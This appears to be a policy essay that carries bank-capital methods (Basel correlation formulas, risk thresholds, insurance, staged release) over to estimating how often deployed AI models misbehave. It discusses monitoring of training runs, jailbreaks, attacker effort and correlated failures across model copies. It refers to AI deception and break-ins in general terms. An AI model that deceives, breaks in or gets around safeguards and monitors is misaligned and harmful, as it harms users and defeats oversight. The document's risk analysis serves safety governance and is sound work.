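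Another option is to treat the whole task as one query. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this with a small agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, scoring each layout by how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. Forecast training also worked there when they estimated each layout's score from a few attempts. For an agent that works for hours on real software, each attempt would be expensive, and the test tasks would still have to include the rare situations in which it misbehaves.

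## What carries over from bank capital rules to AI misbehaviour figures

Several researchers have proposed applying parts of bank regulation to AI. The closest comparison comes from two economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, rewrite the expected-loss formula for a single AI agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

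Severity replaces LGD and is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the company fails to detect and undo in time. Blast radius replaces EAD and covers the accounts, records or money that an action can reach. The first factor, the chance that something goes wrong, grows with the length of the task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 12-step task has a 1.2% chance and a 100-step task has a 9.5% chance. Nagaraj and Lee also separate expected harm, which a company can budget for, from unexpected harm, which its safeguards must be strong enough to contain. They describe all their numbers as illustrative.

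*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) translates six parts of Basel III into rules for the systems that AI developers use internally. Its proposed counterpart to risk-weighted assets is a score that multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Models with high scores would need more testing and more independent audits. The score ranks models by the damage they could do but does not estimate how often they would do it.

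Mehta acknowledges that such ratios could give false assurance, because nobody can audit a model's capability against a balance sheet and no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. He replies that pilot exercises would test the scores before anyone treated them as reliable measurements. Because developers would also have a reason to game the scores, he suggests standard scoring tables that would work like the output floor.

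*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) is about AI models used in finance, where real capital is available. It proposes stress tests for correlated model failures and capital surcharges for highly correlated models.

### Risk thresholds

Bank rules fix an acceptable frequency of failure in advance, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on examples from other industries. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to pose a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year.

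If a risk limit is set beforehand, a company cannot decide that its risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate, as German banks apparently did with their default probabilities. Koessler and colleagues also consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which define what a model may be able to do before it needs extra safeguards, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Basel Committee had similar doubts about banks' estimates but still made its threshold binding, with some margin for error.

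### Which figure for which decision

The table below matches AI figures to decisions by analogy with the bank rules. This matching is an inference and does not appear in any of these proposals.

| Bank figure | What it determines | AI figure | What it would determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Loan pricing and provisions | Base rate | Monitoring, incident response and pricing |
| Unexpected loss | Minimum capital | Tail forecast | Scale of release |
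| Stress loss | Additional buffer | Worst-case finding | Safeguards and access limits |

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks and customers give it a million tasks a month. The developer can expect about 1,000 incidents a month. If each costs $200 to investigate and fix, the developer can hire enough staff to handle them and cover the cost by adding 20 cents to the price of each task.

A tail forecast is useful when a single failure would be serious. In the earlier extrapolation from 1,000 test queries, the chance of at least one failure was about 42% over 100,000 uses. Over 10,000 uses it would be about 5%, so a developer that wanted to keep the chance below 10% could start with a release limited to 10,000 uses.

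A developer cannot tell from a worst-case finding how many incidents to expect, but can remove the conditions that brought out the behaviour, for example by cutting off internet access or restricting who may use the model without filters.

### How developers use the figures now

Current practice fits the last row best. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Tests of these capabilities measure what a model can do, so they resemble worst-case findings more than base rates. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards during training.

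The middle row has less support. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. So an incident and a capability finding led the company to limit the scale of its work, without a forecast of how often failures would occur. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was.

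The first row needs a correction. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. A low base rate would not have justified the extra computing power. A base rate is probably more useful for deciding how many people should review the monitor's alerts than for deciding whether to have a monitor.

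Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Mehta notes that the 2026 rewrite replaced earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review. This is closer to European supervisors' yearly assessment of each bank than to a formula.

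### One average rate, two correlations

A tail forecast also has to allow for failures that happen together. The Basel formula can illustrate this if each use of a model stands in for a borrower and each failure for a default. The systematic factor then represents conditions that all copies of the model share in a given week, such as a faulty change to their instructions. For a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of uses on average, the rate in the worst week out of 1,000 is:

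N[(G(0.001) + √R × 3.090) / √(1 − R)]

With a correlation R of 0.04, the number in the square brackets is −2.523 and the rate is 0.58%. With an R of 0.40, they are −1.466 and 7.1%. The table also gives the rates for milder weeks.

| How bad the week is | Correlation 0.04 | Correlation 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle week (half of all weeks are worse) | 0.08% | 0.003% |
| Only 1 week in 10 is worse | 0.19% | 0.16% |
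| Only 1 week in 100 is worse | 0.37% | 1.8% |
| Only 1 week in 1,000 is worse | 0.58% | 7.1% |

With a million uses a week, the average is 1,000 incidents at either correlation. The worst week in 1,000 would have about 5,800 incidents with the lower correlation and 71,000 with the higher one.

The higher correlation also makes the model look much safer in most weeks than it is on average. In the median week it misbehaves about once in 30,000 uses, because a few very bad weeks account for most of the failures. A developer that measured the rate only in that week would underestimate the average by a factor of 30.

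Neither correlation is an estimate for AI. The Basel Committee uses 0.04 for credit cards, and 0.40 is above the highest correlation in its formula, which is 0.30 for loans to large banks. The formula also assumes that shared conditions follow a normal distribution, which may not be true of faulty updates or new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

### Whether copies of one model fail together

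Borrowers in a recession still have their own savings and customers, but copies of a model have the same weights. A prompt that is likely to make one copy misbehave is therefore equally likely to affect any other copy in the same situation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rates the risk of shared failure highest when all agents use the same base model. Backup agents then give less protection than they appear to, because they can all fail on the same input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, including in healthcare and finance.

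Identical copies need not fail at the same time, however. If a million copies work on different tasks and the mix of tasks stays the same, their failures will be scattered and the weekly rate will be steady. Their failures are highly correlated only if something changes for many copies at once, such as a new instruction from the developer, a jailbreak that spreads among users, or a web page that many agents read. Anthropic's four break-ins all came from one supplier's misconfigured exercises. ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in service.

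Nagaraj and Lee simulate how correlation between agents affects the capital needed per agent to cover recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. One agent alone needs $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, but if the agents share a model, it falls only to $782. The simulation assumes a correlation of 0.55, so it is not evidence that such a correlation exists.

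A company that uses models from several developers may still have shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same places. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company.

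These studies measure wrong answers, faulty code and trading errors. Deception or break-ins may follow a different pattern. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) also shows that estimates of excess agreement can virtually disappear depending on which models and questions the analyst includes and how they define independence. For example, two models may both fail a question only because it is very hard.

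Measuring a model's misbehaviour rate repeatedly would give more direct evidence. For household loans, the Basel Committee calculated the mean and standard deviation of yearly losses, then looked for the correlation that would give its model the same standard deviation. A developer could do the same with weekly misbehaviour rates. If 100,000 uses a week produced an average of 100 incidents and the failures were independent, about 19 weeks out of 20 would have between 80 and 120 incidents. Counts of 20 in one week and 400 in another would point to a shared cause, provided the developer had not changed its monitor in between.

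An experiment would be quicker. The developer could give the same faulty instruction to copies working on many different tasks and count how many misbehave. The result would show how strongly the copies react to a shared change, but not how often such changes happen.

### Harms without a common unit

A bank can add a loss on a mortgage to a loss on a credit card because both are measured in dollars. An AI agent might leak customer records, send a payment to the wrong account and break a regulation, all in one session. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between these harms, so a single total would hide a value judgement.

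A developer can set a separate limit for each kind of harm and accept a set of safeguards only if it meets every limit. This is enough for a release decision, but it does not show which harm the developer should spend more on preventing. Koessler and colleagues suggest common units such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, which would let a company compare hacking with biological risks. These units would probably work for large physical or financial harms but much less well for deception.

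### Substitutes for capital

The lack of an equivalent to capital is a more serious problem. Capital works because a bank can replace lost money with other money, but nobody can recall stolen data once copies are circulating. Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their model, that detecting and reversing errors cannot keep irreversible harm within a strict enough limit. Suppose an agent makes an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 in 0.5% of sessions. Those sessions make up half of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least $25,000, however well the company corrects other errors. The company can bring that average below $25,000 only by preventing such transfers.

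The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop the irreversible action. A company that requires a person to approve every large transfer would avoid some of these losses, so the result applies most strongly to agents that act without approval. Mehta adds that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to banks whose buffers have failed in a crisis, but no one can do anything similar after an AI system causes large-scale harm.

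Liability insurance could replace part of what capital does, because it provides money for victims. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the approach used for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a limit and without proof of negligence, and would have to carry insurance. Without insurance, it might be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the damages in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI companies could be judgment-proof. Trout also expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses, which would help prevent harms that money cannot repair.

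Enough insurance may be hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a mutual, in which AI companies would insure each other, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. A mutual would work badly if its members' models failed under the same conditions, because the members would all claim at once. Bonds would spread the loss to investors outside the industry, but those investors would want to know how likely the disaster was.

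Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group of users before expanding access, limits exposure instead of absorbing losses. In the worst week out of 1,000, the model with a correlation of 0.40 would cause about 710 incidents if it were used 10,000 times, compared with about 71,000 if it were used a million times.

A first stage should also reveal problems before the next one, but this works poorly when failures are highly correlated. In the median week, 10,000 uses of the same model would have a 72% chance of producing no incidents, although the average for that many uses is ten. The developer would have to make each stage long enough to include varied conditions, or create bad conditions through worst-case tests.

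### Users who search for failures

Attackers design prompts to make a particular model fail, whereas recessions aren't designed to hit a particular bank. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, makes them harder to detect and reverse, and gives the agent wider access, all at once. So multiplying the averages of the three factors understates the expected financial loss, giving $838 per session when the true figure is $1,775. Attacks occur in only 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%.

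One proposal is to weigh each attack by the effort it would take instead of by its probability. Testers can estimate how many hours a jailbreak takes to find even if they do not know how many people will try. These estimates would help rank worst-case findings, since a failure that takes ten minutes to provoke is more urgent than one that takes an expert a month. They would need regular updating, because once a jailbreak is published, the next user can copy it with almost no effort.

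Bank supervisors also face banks that look for weaknesses in their tests, such as the US banks that used hedges to lower their stress-test losses. But those banks wanted to reduce their capital requirements, not to cause losses, so the comparison is limited.

### New models and short records

According to Mehta, AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit cycles last years. He would measure risk over similarly short periods and tighten controls immediately after a dangerous test result. A developer could also stop relying on each tail forecast once the model or its standing instructions change. The failure of OFHEO's model, which nobody re-estimated, supports such a rule even for slower-moving risks.

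Short records affect the three AI figures differently. A worst-case test does not need a long history, and base rates need many uses, which a popular model provides within days. But a million uses in the same week are close to a single observation of shared conditions, just as a hundred banks in the same recession are. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these quantities from real deployments the central open problem. Mehta notes that supervisors needed decades of regulatory reporting before they could measure the connections between the largest banks, and he proposes a common reporting system for AI incidents to start collecting such data.

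AI developers can gather data faster than banks. If shared conditions change from week to week, two years of operation give 104 observations, about as many as a bank gets from a century of yearly data. The useful number is smaller, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other and the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. Even so, the developer could make a rough estimate of the worst week in 50. An estimate of the worst week in 1,000 would still depend almost entirely on the assumed correlation and distribution.
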